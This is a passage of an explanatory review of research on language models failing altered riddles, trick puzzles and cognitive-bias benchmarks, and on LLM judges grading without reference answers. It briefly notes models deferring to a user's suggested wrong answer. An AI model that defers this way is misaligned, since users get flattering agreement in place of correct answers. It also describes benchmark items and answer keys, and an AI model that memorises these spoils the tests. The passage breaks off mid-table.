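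Only 59 of the 256 items passed, or 23%. This included 22 of the 128 items the models had to invent and 37 of the 128 they had to find. The researchers then asked each model to explain what was wrong with its failed items and try again, which raised the average pass rate to 44%. Much of that gain seems to have come from simply trying again. Of the second attempts that failed, 85% failed in the same way as before, compared with about 75% expected by chance given how common each type of failure was. Models marketed for reasoning gained no more from the second attempt than the others.

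One of the main reasons invented items failed was that they were variations on existing CRT questions, as one would expect from models that have learned the templates better than the principle. In a session where it had to find an item, OpenAI's o4-mini submitted the lily-pad riddle, describing it as widely shared and "not part of CRT tests". It submitted the same riddle again after it attempted to criticize its own work.

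The low pass rates probably exaggerate the problem. If each of the three graders independently rejected 15% of good items by mistake, 39% of good items would fail. Human checkers agreed only moderately with the graders' verdicts (0.54 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), though the checkers at first agreed no better with each other. The researchers also didn't give people the same task, and many people who can solve the bat-and-ball problem would struggle to invent another puzzle like it.

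The lily-pad mistake is harder to excuse because avoiding it required no inventiveness. The instructions ruled out existing CRT items, and the researchers note that models can list the original items when asked. o4-mini failed to use that ability to check its choice, even on a second attempt.

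## What happens when a famous puzzle is altered or a new trap is written?

If a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00, the ball costs 10 cents. A model that works from the words of the question should find this easy, but one that recognises the famous puzzle and gives its published solution will answer 5 cents. Altered puzzles all look familiar but have a different answer, so recalling the published one produces an error.

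The same change helped davinci-003, which always answered with the difference between the two numbers, but it makes the test harder for a model that has learned to solve the original.

The method also works on riddles. In one, two fathers and two sons go fishing and catch three fish, exactly one each. This is possible because they are a grandfather, a father and a son, and the second man is both a father and a son. In the altered version they catch four fish, so they can simply be four people. A model that still answers "grandfather, father and son" leaves one fish unaccounted for. The altered riddle is easier than the original, so a model that solves only the original probably remembered the answer.

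### Riddles with the trick removed

The fishing riddle comes from *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026), which tested nine models on 30 pairs of riddles. The researchers collected the riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. Each model answered every question ten times, with a one-sentence explanation. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, marked the answers against a key and agreed closely with a human marker.

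On average, the nine models got 84.9% of the genuine riddles right but only 50.7% of the altered ones. In about nine out of ten errors on the altered riddles, the model treated the riddle as if it still contained a trick. The table gives each model's raw scores, which differ by a few points from the paper's statistical estimates. The last column shows how many of the 30 genuine riddles the model could complete almost word for word from the first 40% of the text.

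| | Genuine riddles | Altered riddles | Completed from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3% | 47.0% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 46.1% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0% | 39.3% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5% | 50.7% | 3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4% | 50.4% | 10% |

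Of Anthropic's two models, Opus scored 23 percentage points higher than the smaller Haiku on genuine riddles but 23 points lower on altered ones. Someone choosing between them by score would therefore pick Opus based on the genuine riddles and Haiku based on the altered ones.

Models that could complete more riddles from memory also solved more of the original ones. At the level of individual riddles, the better a model could complete a riddle from memory, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. The effect was modest. If a model had a 50% chance of solving either version, a recall score one standard deviation higher would correspond to about 59% on the original and 43% on the altered version.

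Memorisation doesn't always lead to the error. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed as many riddles from memory as Opus 4.6 but lost only 10 points on the altered versions, while Opus lost 63. Fascendini and colleagues report that no model used an extended reasoning mode, but they describe switching it off only for Qwen, so default settings may explain part of the difference.

The researchers also gave six riddles each to 100 adults at Princeton University. Unlike the models, the adults did better on the altered riddles, getting 80.5% of them right compared with 50.5% of the genuine ones. They looked for a trick in 12% of the altered riddles, while the models did so in 50%.

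This shows that most of the altered questions are answerable, but the comparison isn't quite fair. The researchers excluded answers from people who already knew the riddle, so no one left in the sample had a memorized solution to mislead them. A closer comparison would test people who know the originals by heart. Some of them would probably miss the change too, as people miss the error when they hear that Moses took the animals onto the Ark.

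### Easier puzzles, lower scores

Riddles depend on wordplay, and a model might look for a trick just because riddles usually have one. A similar pattern appears in altered logic puzzles and school problems, which involve less wordplay.

In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) made trivial versions of 97 well-known puzzles. In one of the original puzzles, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour?

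Each meeting takes one chameleon from each of two colours and adds two to the third, so the difference between any two colours either stays the same or changes by 3. For one colour to take over, the other two must both reach zero, which is possible only if their starting difference is a multiple of 3. The differences in the original puzzle are 2, 2 and 4, so no colour can take over. The altered version starts with 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so each purple chameleon can meet a yellow one, and all 47 end up maroon.

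OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, correctly answered yes to the altered version, but its reasoning was invalid. It adapted the old proof, found that the proof no longer ruled out an all-maroon island, and concluded that one must be possible. It never found the simple pairing. A test that scores only final answers would count this response as correct, but a judge would be wrong to accept the same argument from another model.

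Most models did much worse on the trivial versions. GPT-4o fell from 75.3% on the originals to 19.6%, o1 from 86.7% to 59.8%, and OpenAI's later o3 from 87.6% to 74.2%.

Malek and colleagues reworded 64 of the easier, altered puzzles to check whether the models lacked the ability to solve them. They kept the logic but changed the setting, so that the chameleons became football fans who switch teams. All nine models tested on these did better on the reworded puzzles than on the altered ones, by 5 to 19 percentage points. GPT-4o, for example, rose from 33% to 52%. The altered puzzles were therefore hard partly because they resembled the famous ones. On this smaller set, o3 did no worse on the altered puzzles (75%) than on the originals (73%).

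The 149 variants in *Phantom Recall* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) come from only 25 famous puzzles. In one original, a condemned man can choose a room of lions that haven't eaten for three years, which is safe because the lions are dead. In the variant, the lions haven't eaten for three days, but one model still chose that room, reasoning that they would be dead or too weak to attack. The leading models were nearly perfect on the original puzzles, but on the variants o3 scored 59.7%, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4%, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 54.4% and GPT-4o 29.5%.

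The largest drops were on school problems. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Recitation over Reasoning*, tested models on 158 pairs of problems in Chinese, mostly at primary-school level. In one original problem, two cars start 300 km apart and drive towards each other at 60 and 70 km/h, so they meet after about 2.3 hours. In the altered version, they drive away from each other and never meet. Scores fell by 52 percentage points on average. The best model on the altered problems, o1, fell from 86.1% to 29.9%. Yan and colleagues had chosen originals that leading models could already solve, which probably widened the gap.

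The altered problems that had no solution were especially hard, and no model scored above 15% on them without extra help. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 scored 3%, and only 11% after the researchers told it to follow the wording literally and showed it another unsolvable problem. An AI judge that treats every question as solvable may reward a confident solution to an impossible one.

### Longer reasoning does not always help

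Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* that even a model that reasons at length may identify a change to a puzzle and then reject it. They altered the classic problem about a breeding pair of rabbits, whose numbers grow in the Fibonacci sequence, by making the rabbits permanently infertile, so the population should stay the same. A reasoning model rejected this reading as trivial, concluded that the rabbits must be only temporarily infertile, and went back to the Fibonacci sequence.

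They tested several models with their reasoning mode off and on, which is a cleaner comparison than one between different models. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 80 altered puzzles, which were variations on ten basic ideas.

| | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.7% | 37.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 64.5% | 38.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.3% | 52.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.9% | 65.6% |

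Strictly limiting the length of Qwen3-32B's reasoning raised its score on altered competition maths problems from 30% to 51%, but lowered its score on the original problems from 73% to 29%, so it was not a good solution. A longer chain of thought can help a model solve a hard problem, but it can also lead the model to go back to solving the familiar version of a problem that has been altered.

Other studies are more favourable to reasoning models. In *Phantom Recall*, o3 solved 48 variants that GPT-4o missed, while GPT-4o solved only three that o3 missed. Malek and colleagues also found that reasoning models and newer models generally did better. However, o3 and GPT-4o differ in more than whether they reason at length, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of long reasoning. Yan and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without long reasoning and found little difference on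 altered problems.

Newer models have narrowed the gap, but unevenly. GPT-4o scored only about 20% to 30% on three of the 2025 sets of altered questions, and 48% on the altered puzzles of Jang and colleagues. OpenAI's o3 did far better than GPT-4o on the two sets that included both models. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a fairly small gap on the altered riddles in 2026, but Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, also newer than o3, missed more than half of them. The sets differ too much to compare results directly across years. Several are also public, so a later model may do well because its training data included the altered versions.

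### Are the altered questions fair?

An answer marked wrong doesn't always mean the model reasoned badly. Some altered questions have more than one sensible answer, and some alterations look like typing errors.

The ant puzzle in *Phantom Recall* is a good example. In the original, three ants stand at the corners of a triangle and each picks a direction at random. They avoid a collision only if all three go the same way, which happens in 2 of the 8 cases, so the probability of a collision is 3/4. In the variant, the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction". The answer key gives 0 because all three go clockwise, but that choice doesn't seem random. One model explicitly interpreted the phrase as picking a random direction and answered 3/4, as a careful person might.

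Another puzzle asks how a dog crossed a river without getting its fur wet. According to the answer key, the dog was bald. The river could also have been frozen, but Mukhopadhyay and colleagues count an answer as correct only if it matches the key. They rewrote 43 open-ended variants to narrow the possible answers and, for this one, asked which of the two explanations was more likely. Ice is unlikely because the scene is a hot, rainy day, but the choice still seems a strange test of logic.

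Translation can also introduce ambiguity. The Chinese version of the altered car problem clearly says that the cars drive away from each other. The researchers' English translation says they travel "in the opposite directions", which is also true of two cars driving towards each other. The researchers report that o1 fails the English version too, but that failure is weak evidence of recall.

Fascendini and colleagues scored the answers twice to deal with ambiguity. Under the strict method, they accepted only the intended answer. The permissive method also allowed other answers that made sense. In one altered riddle, a cowboy rides in on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Monday. A model could pass under the permissive method by saying that his horse was called Sunday, as in the original riddle, as long as it also said that he left on the day Monday. The scores above use the permissive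 method, and the models still did much worse on the altered riddles. A few items remain doubtful. For example, the answer key gives 25 December as the end of Christmas, but it may end later for people who celebrate Twelfth Night.

The typing-error objection is harder to dismiss, because a user whose question is one word away from a famous puzzle may well have meant the famous one. Jang and colleagues saw models reason this way. When they told one model that a puzzle was not the Tower of Hanoi, a well-known problem about moving discs between pegs, it treated the statement as a typo.

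Yan and colleagues tested this explanation by telling the models that the problems were correct and should be read literally. Scores on the altered problems rose by about 5 percentage points, leaving most of the 52-point gap. The instruction also led some models to treat ordinary wording as suspect, and Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the original problems fell from 82% to 44%. When Jang and colleagues tried three similar hints on Qwen3-32B, its score on altered competition problems rose from 30% to between 36% and 43%.

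Assuming typing errors therefore seems to explain some of the models' failures but probably not most, unless the models also discounted the instruction. Silently correcting a question is also worse in a judge than in a chat assistant, which may save the user some trouble by guessing what they meant. A judge that grades an answer against a different question may mark a correct answer as wrong. The best response to an odd question is to point out the oddity and say which version one is answering, but a test that scores only the final answer gives no credit for this.

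### Newly written traps

An altered puzzle tests whether a model relies on its memory of the original. The tester has to write new traps to find out how the model handles unfamiliar ones.

One such question spread online in February 2026. Someone wants to wash their car, the car wash is a short distance away, and they ask whether to walk or drive. The short distance suggests walking, but the car has to be there too. An AI vendor tried the question on 53 models and on a sample of people. Only 71.5% of the people answered correctly, which is a reason not to read too much into one wrong answer from a model. The question also stopped being new once it had spread online.

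Avena and colleagues assembled a larger set of 20 probability problems in which intuition tends to mislead. They wrote some themselves and reworded others to make them hard to recognise. They tested eight models, each with and without written reasoning, on these problems and on 50 ordinary textbook exercises. The average score was 0.96 on the textbook exercises and 0.59 on the counterintuitive problems, where ChatGPT 5.4 with reasoning scored highest, at 0.84. The two sets were not matched for difficulty, so the traps may not account for the whole gap. Scores fell by an average of more than 20% from famous paradoxes to their disguised versions.

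One of their problems looks like the Monty Hall problem but has the opposite answer. In the original, a contestant picks one of three doors, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens another door with no car behind it. Switching to the remaining door then wins the car two times out of three. In the new version, the doors hide a car, an ordinary sheep and a valuable sheep, and the contestant wants the valuable sheep. The host can't tell the two sheep apart. He opens an unchosen door that hides a sheep, picking at random if there are two, and reveals the ordinary sheep.

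If the contestant's first door hides the valuable sheep, the host was certain to show the ordinary one. If it hides the car, he had a one-half chance of showing it. The first door can't hide the ordinary sheep, since the contestant has just seen it elsewhere. The probability that the first door hides the valuable sheep is therefore

(1/3 × 1) / (1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2) = 2/3,

so the contestant should not switch. Several models recommended switching, as in the original.

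The researchers also added misleading suggestions to the problems, worded as a user's opinion about the answer. A wrong answer alone reduced accuracy by 11% relative to the model's earlier score, and a wrong answer with a fallacious argument written by the researchers reduced it by 7%. The biggest drop, 34%, came from a wrong answer and explanation that one of the models had produced in the earlier test. That drop would take a model's accuracy from 0.59 to about 0.39. Every configuration lost some accuracy, and written reasoning did not clearly reduce the loss.

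This last condition resembles judging without a reference answer, where the judge also has to assess a model's plausible argument for a wrong answer. But the models were solving the problems rather than grading the suggestion, and some of the drop may reflect deference to the user. The suggestions were also probably more persuasive than the average wrong answer, because the researchers took each one from the best-performing model that had made a mistake on that problem. Even so, a model's score when it answers a trap question on its own may overstate how well it would resist the same trap after another model has argued for the wrong answer.

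## Does passing the puzzles carry over to anchoring, framing and other biases?

Current evidence suggests that passing the puzzles mostly does not carry over to other biases. GPT-4 never gave the lure on Hagendorff and colleagues' CRT items, yet *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) lists it among the models that showed three other human biases more strongly. Newer models still shift their estimates towards an irrelevant number, and longer reasoning has not reliably prevented this. But biases are harder to measure than puzzle errors, and some reported biases may come from the tests themselves.

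### Measuring a shift

Most bias vignettes, unlike the puzzles, have no single correct answer. (The Linda problem, which GPT-3 got wrong, is an exception because probability theory determines the answer.) Suppose a model is asked, as a marketing manager, what share of a budget to spend on social media. Both 30% and 50% are defensible. But if it answers 30% to the plain question and 50% when the prompt first asks whether it intends to spend more than 87%, the 87 has probably influenced it.

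Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, scores the difference between the two answers as

s = k(μT − μC)/(n − 1).

Here μC is the average option number the model chooses in the control version, which lacks the irrelevant feature, μT is the average in the treatment version, which includes it, and n is the number of options. The direction parameter k is set to +1 or −1 for each item so that a positive score means the model's answers shifted in the direction people's answers usually do.

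In the budget example, let the options run from 1 (0%) to 11 (100%) in steps of ten percentage points. The model chooses option 4 on average without the anchor and option 6 with it. The anchor is high, so k = +1 and

s = 1 × (6 − 4)/(11 − 1) = 0.2.

If the anchor had been 5% and the answers had stayed the same, k would be −1 and the score −0.2, because the model's answer would have moved away from the anchor.

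A score of 0 means only that the answer didn't change. A model that always spends the whole budget on social media would score 0 too. The method also assumes that the added feature is irrelevant, which is debatable even here. Someone who asks whether you will spend more than 87% may be hinting at what they expect, and a helpful assistant might reasonably adjust its answer.

### What two large surveys found

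Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) built the largest set of paired vignettes for *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*. They wrote a control and a treatment template for each of 30 biases, then had GPT-4o fill in the details for 200 management scenarios. The set has five tests for each combination of bias and scenario, or 30,000 in total. They checked 300 of these by hand and found three with flaws that could affect the result.

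Each bias tested appeared in at least some of the 20 models. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average was 0.41 for framing, 0.39 for anchoring and 0.33 for loss aversion (giving a loss more weight than an equal gain). In the framing test, the models rated the same result described either positively or negatively, such as 80% of customers satisfied or 20% dissatisfied.

More capable models were not clearly less biased. Malberg and colleagues found no general relationship between a model's bias and its position on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's votes. GPT-4o scored 0.60 on anchoring, while the older GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.35. On the CRT, by contrast, errors fell sharply from one generation of OpenAI's models to the next. Malberg and colleagues did not give their models the CRT, so this contrast is between studies with different models.

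The smallest model, a 1-billion-parameter version of Llama, looked unusually unbiased, but it failed to choose any option in 33% of the tests. A low rate of human-like errors may just mean that a model can't do the task, as with the atypical answers that weak models gave to CRT items.

Some vignettes are also weaker tests than others. Information bias, the tendency to seek information that could not change a decision, had the highest average score, 0.54. In the control version, the model reports how confident it is in a plan, while in the treatment version it reports whether it needs more information. A careful manager could be fairly confident and still want to know more, so this score probably overstates the bias.

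In *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) worked with psychologists on 220 scenarios covering eight biases. They made 25 variants of each scenario and wrote every variant at five levels of detail. A model's score was how often it gave the answer that counted as biased. Across more than 2.8 million responses from 45 models, average scores ranged from 17.8% for OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini to 57.3% for a tiny version of Qwen. GPT-4.1, which does not produce a long chain of thought before answering, scored almost the same as o4-mini, at 17.9%.

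Comparing models of the same size and family gives a better idea of what reasoning training adds. The table shows the percentage of biased answers. DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model, and two of the models below were trained on its outputs.

| | Anchoring | Framing | Average of eight biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 27.7% | 39.8% | 30.6% |
| QwQ-32B, a reasoning model | 22.4% | 18.2% | 20.0% |
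| Qwen 32B trained on R1's outputs | 27.2% | 13.5% | 22.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 35.0% | 30.3% | 26.0% |
| Llama 70B trained on R1's outputs | 37.6% | 28.3% | 26.2% |

Knipper and colleagues conclude that reasoning models resist framing better but show no comparable gain on other biases. Their figures only partly support this. QwQ gave fewer biased answers than Qwen2.5-32B on all eight biases, with the largest improvement on framing. The Llama model hardly changed on framing and did no better overall. Reasoning training seems to have helped the Qwen models more than the Llama one, and the data don't show why.

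The framing result may also be weaker evidence about bias than it appears. In the researchers' example, one surgeon has an 11% mortality rate and the other an 83% success rate. Choosing the second counts as bias, because the first succeeds 89% of the time. This is close to a trap item, because it has a right answer that can be found with one subtraction. A reasoning model should do well on it for the same reason it does well on the bat-and-ball problem.

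Another of their examples asks which of two people is a therapist, the one in overalls and boots or the one in dress trousers and a shirt. The answer key treats "either could be" as the unbiased answer. But electricians wear overalls more often than therapists do, so the clothes are evidence, and the person in the shirt is a sensible guess. Models did worst on this kind of question, perhaps partly because the key counts such guesses as biased.

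Another weakness of the scoring is that it counted responses unrelated to the options as resistance to bias. More detailed prompts cut biased answers about vivid, easily remembered events from 28% to as little as 13%, but they raised another bias, blaming a person's character for behaviour that circumstances might explain, from 33% to as much as 48%.

### Training that removes one error and adds another

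Hagendorff and colleagues suspected that training on human feedback had helped ChatGPT avoid the CRT lures. Itzhak and colleagues studied the same kind of training, along with instruction tuning, in which a model learns from examples of instructions and good responses. They found that tuned models from the GPT-3, Mistral and T5 families showed more bias than untuned ones.

One of the biases was the decoy effect. For example, a buyer is choosing between a cheap laptop and a fast one, and the shop adds a third that costs as much as the fast one but is slower. Nobody should want the third laptop, but it makes the fast one look better. Another bias was the certainty effect, an excessive preference for a guaranteed outcome over a likely one. The researchers also tested belief bias, the tendency to accept an invalid argument because its conclusion is believable, which would be a serious fault in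 a judge.

The same tuning stage could therefore stop a model from falling for the CRT lures and give it these biases. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), however, traces such biases mainly to pretraining, the first and largest stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. It covers the 30 biases in Malberg's set and two more that the researchers added because those two became more apparent after tuning. The two findings are compatible if tuning mostly strengthens or weakens tendencies the model already has.

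### Does more reasoning help?

If biases come from answering too quickly, a model that reasons for longer should be less biased. Kraishan tested this with 30 of Malberg's vignettes, five for each of six biases. The six were anchoring, framing, loss aversion, escalation of commitment (sticking with a failing decision because one made it), availability (overestimating how likely something is after a recent example) and confirmation bias (discounting evidence against one's own view).

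The seven models came from four families. Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3 each had one reasoning model and one that answered without extended reasoning, while GPT-5.1 was a single model run with reasoning on and off. Every model answered each version of each vignette ten times at each setting, for a total of 12,350 calls.

Kraishan asked for different limits on reasoning, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words), and recorded how many tokens each model used. The table shows the average number used at each requested limit.

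| | Limit 0 | Limit 1,024 | Limit 4,096 | Limit 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 437 | 575 | 620 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 | 116 | 118 | 118 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | could not switch off | 1,555 | 1,605 | 1,617 |
| Qwen3 | could not switch off | 1,321 | 1,440 | 1,436 |

GPT-5.1 reasoned for the same length of time at the highest setting as at the lowest positive one, although the requested limits suggested up to eight times as much reasoning. Kraishan therefore used the recorded tokens to measure how much the model reasoned.

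The reasoning models were not reliably less biased than their counterparts in the same model families. Their bias scores, which ignore the direction of the shift, were higher by 0.031 on average (95% interval −0.010 to +0.074, p = .157), a difference that could easily be chance. The difference had the same direction in all four families, but they answered the same 30 vignettes, so these are not four independent results. The interval leaves little room for a large benefit, since its lower end is a reduction of only 0.010 and the scores were mostly between 0.24 and 0.30.

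More reasoning did not reliably reduce bias within any one model either. Claude is the cleanest test because its reasoning ranged from nothing to several hundred tokens, and its bias stayed flat. GPT-5.1's bias rose slightly with the number of tokens, but its reasoning was in effect either off or on. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 always used at least several hundred tokens, so their results can't show what happens when a model starts to reason. The study also has no data on reasoning beyond roughly 3,400 tokens, and five vignettes are a narrow basis for a conclusion about any one bias.

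Anchoring persisted even at the longest reasoning observed. Its average score of 0.163 is a shift of about 16 percentage points on the 11-option scale. Anchoring is the bias most likely to worry someone who uses an AI judge, since a grading prompt may include an earlier score.

The contrast with the CRT makes sense if reasoning helps mainly when the answer can be calculated. A model that writes an equation for the bat and ball will find that 10 cents doesn't fit. No calculation shows that 50% of a marketing budget is too much, so a model can reason at length about the campaign and still start from the number in the prompt.

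Kraishan also told the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering. Anchoring fell on all five vignettes, but by only 0.015 on average (p = .057), and it rose in DeepSeek's non-reasoning model. Even if the effect is real, it removes less than a tenth of the bias.

### Biases that run backwards

Anchoring was the only one of the six biases that went in the same direction as in humans. Average scores for framing, loss aversion, confirmation bias and escalation of commitment were negative in all seven models, and those for availability were negative in six.

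| | Average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | +0.163 | +0.111 to +0.215 |
| Availability | −0.035 | −0.068 to +0.005 |
| Escalation of commitment | −0.070 | −0.119 to −0.031 |
| Confirmation bias | −0.139 | −0.249 to −0.043 |
| Framing | −0.336 | −0.403 to −0.245 |
| Loss aversion | −0.586 | −0.914 to +0.031 |

Only anchoring and framing remained statistically significant after Kraishan corrected for testing six biases at once. A negative score could mean that a model makes errors people don't. This is plausible, since the survey *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (2024) cites earlier work in which models answered mathematical questions irrationally in ways that people don't. But a negative score could also mean that the model answered rationally, that it overcorrected for a bias described in its training data, or that the test was flawed.

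The rational explanation works best for loss aversion. These vignettes offer a sure gain or a coin toss between a larger gain and a loss. Kraishan suggests that the models may simply have chosen whichever option paid more on average, and that this is what produced the negative scores. If the sure gain is a and the coin toss either wins λa or loses a, the toss is worth

(λa − a)/2 = a(λ − 1)/2

on average, which exceeds a only if λ is greater than 3. Malberg and colleagues require only that λ be greater than 2, though they describe the gamble as the more profitable choice. With a sure $100 and λ = 2.5, the gamble is worth $75. Taking the sure money is then the better choice on average, and the benchmark would still count it as loss aversion.

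The loss-aversion items also don't measure a shift in the usual sense, because their two versions contain the same options in swapped positions. A model that prefers the same option both times is perfectly consistent but gets a large score, which counts as strong bias. This also affects the comparison between reasoning models and their siblings, because loss aversion had by far the largest average score of the six.

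Rationality can't explain the framing result, because a rational model would give "80% satisfied" and "20% dissatisfied" the same rating and score 0. A score of −0.336 on a seven-option scale means that the model rated the negative description two options better than the positive one.

Overcorrection could explain it. Models are trained on a great deal of text about cognitive biases, and Kraishan suggests that tuning may have pushed them past neutral. Malberg's results contain two possible examples. The models in that study tended to prefer change to the status quo, and to sell an asset that had fallen in value while keeping one that had risen. Many investors do the opposite, and investment guides warn against it, so the models may have picked up their preference from those warnings. The models' preferences may also just have been reasonable. Disguising the vignettes could help distinguish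 these explanations, because a habit learned from textbook examples should weaken when the scenario no longer resembles one, much as models did better on altered puzzles once researchers had changed the setting.

The more mundane possibility is a sign error. Malberg and colleagues usually subtract the treatment answer from the control answer, while Kraishan subtracts the control from the treatment. Kraishan reports applying the benchmark's k as specified, so unless the sign of k changed, the same behaviour would get opposite scores in the two papers.

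Suppose a model rates a project 6 out of 7 when the description is positive (the control) and 4 when it is negative (the treatment), as a person might. With k = +1, the two formulas give

Malberg: (6 − 4)/6 = +0.33

Kraishan: (4 − 6)/(7 − 1) = −0.33.

The published averages have opposite signs for both framing (+0.41 and −0.336) and loss aversion (+0.33 and −0.586). The sign could have stayed the same for anchoring because the benchmark also has a longer formula, which measures how far each answer is from a reference value. If that value is the anchor, a model whose answer moves up towards a high anchor gets a positive score under both methods.

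Kraishan instead points to differences in sampling, the small number of items and the newer models, and argues that chance in the choice of vignettes would not give all seven models the same sign. But a scoring error would. The formulas alone don't show whether there was one, since neither paper lists k for each item, but somebody could check using the code and data Kraishan has released. If there was an error, most of the biases reported as reversed actually ran in the usual human direction. The comparison between reasoning models and their counterparts would still hold, because it doesn't depend on the sign.

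Similar caution applies to *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B on Malberg's vignettes and reports average shifts of −2.7 to −7.7 percentage points. These are raw differences between treatment and control, and the paper describes no adjustment for the direction in which each bias shifts people's answers. A negative average across several biases therefore doesn't show that the models resisted or reversed them.

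### Can instructions or steering remove the bias?

Huang and colleagues also tried telling the models to avoid bias, for example by thinking carefully and relying only on objective facts. The effect depended on the type of bias. Without the instruction, the models picked the first option on multiple-choice opinion questions 77% to 79% of the time, against 37% expected by chance. The instruction made their choices much less dependent on the order of the options, a gain of 40.5 points on a 100-point scale. On Malberg's vignettes, it made the models do slightly worse, reducing the share of answers that matched the control by 4.4 points.

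A similar instruction had helped davinci-003 with semantic illusions, probably because the model could look for a specific false assumption. A general warning about bias doesn't identify the feature the model should ignore, and may change the answer for other reasons.

The researchers then tried to remove the biases by altering the two open models' internal activity. They measured how this activity differed between prompts that encouraged a mental shortcut and prompts that discouraged it, and subtracted the difference while the model was answering. This method, activation steering, reduced biased answers by 26% to 32%. But it achieved only 1.6% more than subtracting a random direction, so much of the reduction may have come from disturbing the models in general. Steering against the judgement biases also lowered Qwen's average score on 25 other benchmarks by 19 percentage points, and Llama's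 by less than one.

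## Must a judge be able to solve a problem in order to grade it?

A judge with no reference answer and no quick way to check a response usually has to be able to solve the problem in order to grade it. But that ability isn't enough, because models often misjudge answers to problems they can solve. How much a tempting wrong answer damages grading also depends on whether the judge and the model it grades both fall for it.

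### A judge that compares answers with its own

In *Competence, Not Accuracy*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) treat a judge with no reference answer as a hidden solver, which works out its own answer and approves a candidate answer only if the two match. The paper measures how well the judge grades by its discriminability (AUC), the probability that it scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A judge that guesses has an AUC of 0.5.

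Suppose a question has k possible answers and the judge finds the right one with probability c. Suppose also that the judge answers independently of the candidate and, when wrong, is equally likely to give any of the k − 1 wrong answers.

The judge approves a correct candidate whenever its own answer is correct, so the true positive rate, T, is c. It approves a wrong candidate only when it makes the same mistake. The judge errs with probability 1 − c, and one in every k − 1 of its errors matches the candidate, so the false positive rate, F, is (1 − c)/(k − 1).

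The judge ranks a correct answer above a wrong one if it approves the first and rejects the second. It ties them if it approves both or rejects both. Counting ties as half gives

AUC = T(1 − F) + ½[TF + (1 − T)(1 − F)] = ½(1 + T − F).

Substituting the two rates gives

AUC = ½ + (ck − 1)/(2(k − 1)).

A judge that solves 70% of four-option questions (c = 0.7, k = 4) approves 70% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, so its AUC is ½ + (2.8 − 1)/6 = 0.8.

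The AUC is above 0.5 only if c is greater than 1/k, so the judge must solve the questions more often than someone who guesses. Random noise in the judge's scores pulls the AUC towards 0.5 but never past it.

### Why a shared lure does more damage

Mistakes on trap items don't fall evenly, because each item has a lure that attracts most of them. Chen and colleagues also give a more general formula that allows for this:

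AUC = ½(1 + c − ρ),

where ρ is the chance that the judge's own answer matches a wrong candidate. They did not apply it to trap items, so what follows is an illustration and not one of their results. The table shows the AUC of two judges, one that solves 70% of the items and one that solves 40%.

| Where the errors fall | ρ | AUC if c = 0.7 | AUC if c = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text, and no two errors coincide | 0 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
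| Evenly over three wrong options | (1 − c)/3 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Always on the lure | 1 − c | 0.70 | 0.40 |

If every error is the lure, the AUC is ½(1 + c − (1 − c)), which equals c. The weaker judge then grades worse than a coin toss, because it approves the lure more often than the right answer. It still solves more than the 25% of questions that guessing among four options would get right, so solving more questions than a guesser is necessary for useful grading but not sufficient.

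The formula is also a reason to score trap items in three categories: correct, intuitive and atypical. If every wrong candidate is the lure, ρ is the judge's own rate of intuitive answers. On Hagendorff and colleagues' CRT figures, the AUC would be 0.98 for GPT-4, 0.72 for ChatGPT-3.5 and 0.125 for davinci-003. The older and less capable curie would get 0.47, because most of its errors were atypical and would not match the lure. Davinci-003's multiple-choice results are consistent with its low AUC, since it picked the lure about six times as often as the right answer.

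### How well the model fits real judges

Chen and colleagues tested their model with a program that improves an AI agent by rewriting its instructions. The program keeps a rewrite only if the agent then answers more test questions correctly, which the program normally checks against an answer key. The researchers also had a judge score the same answers without the key, but the program did not use those scores to decide which rewrites to keep. The agent was Claude Haiku and the main judge was Claude Sonnet, both made by Anthropic.

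A judge can get an AUC above 0.5 without reading the answers. Easy questions get more correct answers, so a judge that gives high scores whenever a question looks easy will seem to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Where possible, the researchers therefore compared only answers to the same question. On factual questions, this lowered Sonnet's AUC from 0.855 to 0.735. They could not make this correction for GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, because the agent answered each one only once.

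| Task | Judge | Judge's own accuracy | Highest AUC the model allows | Measured AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
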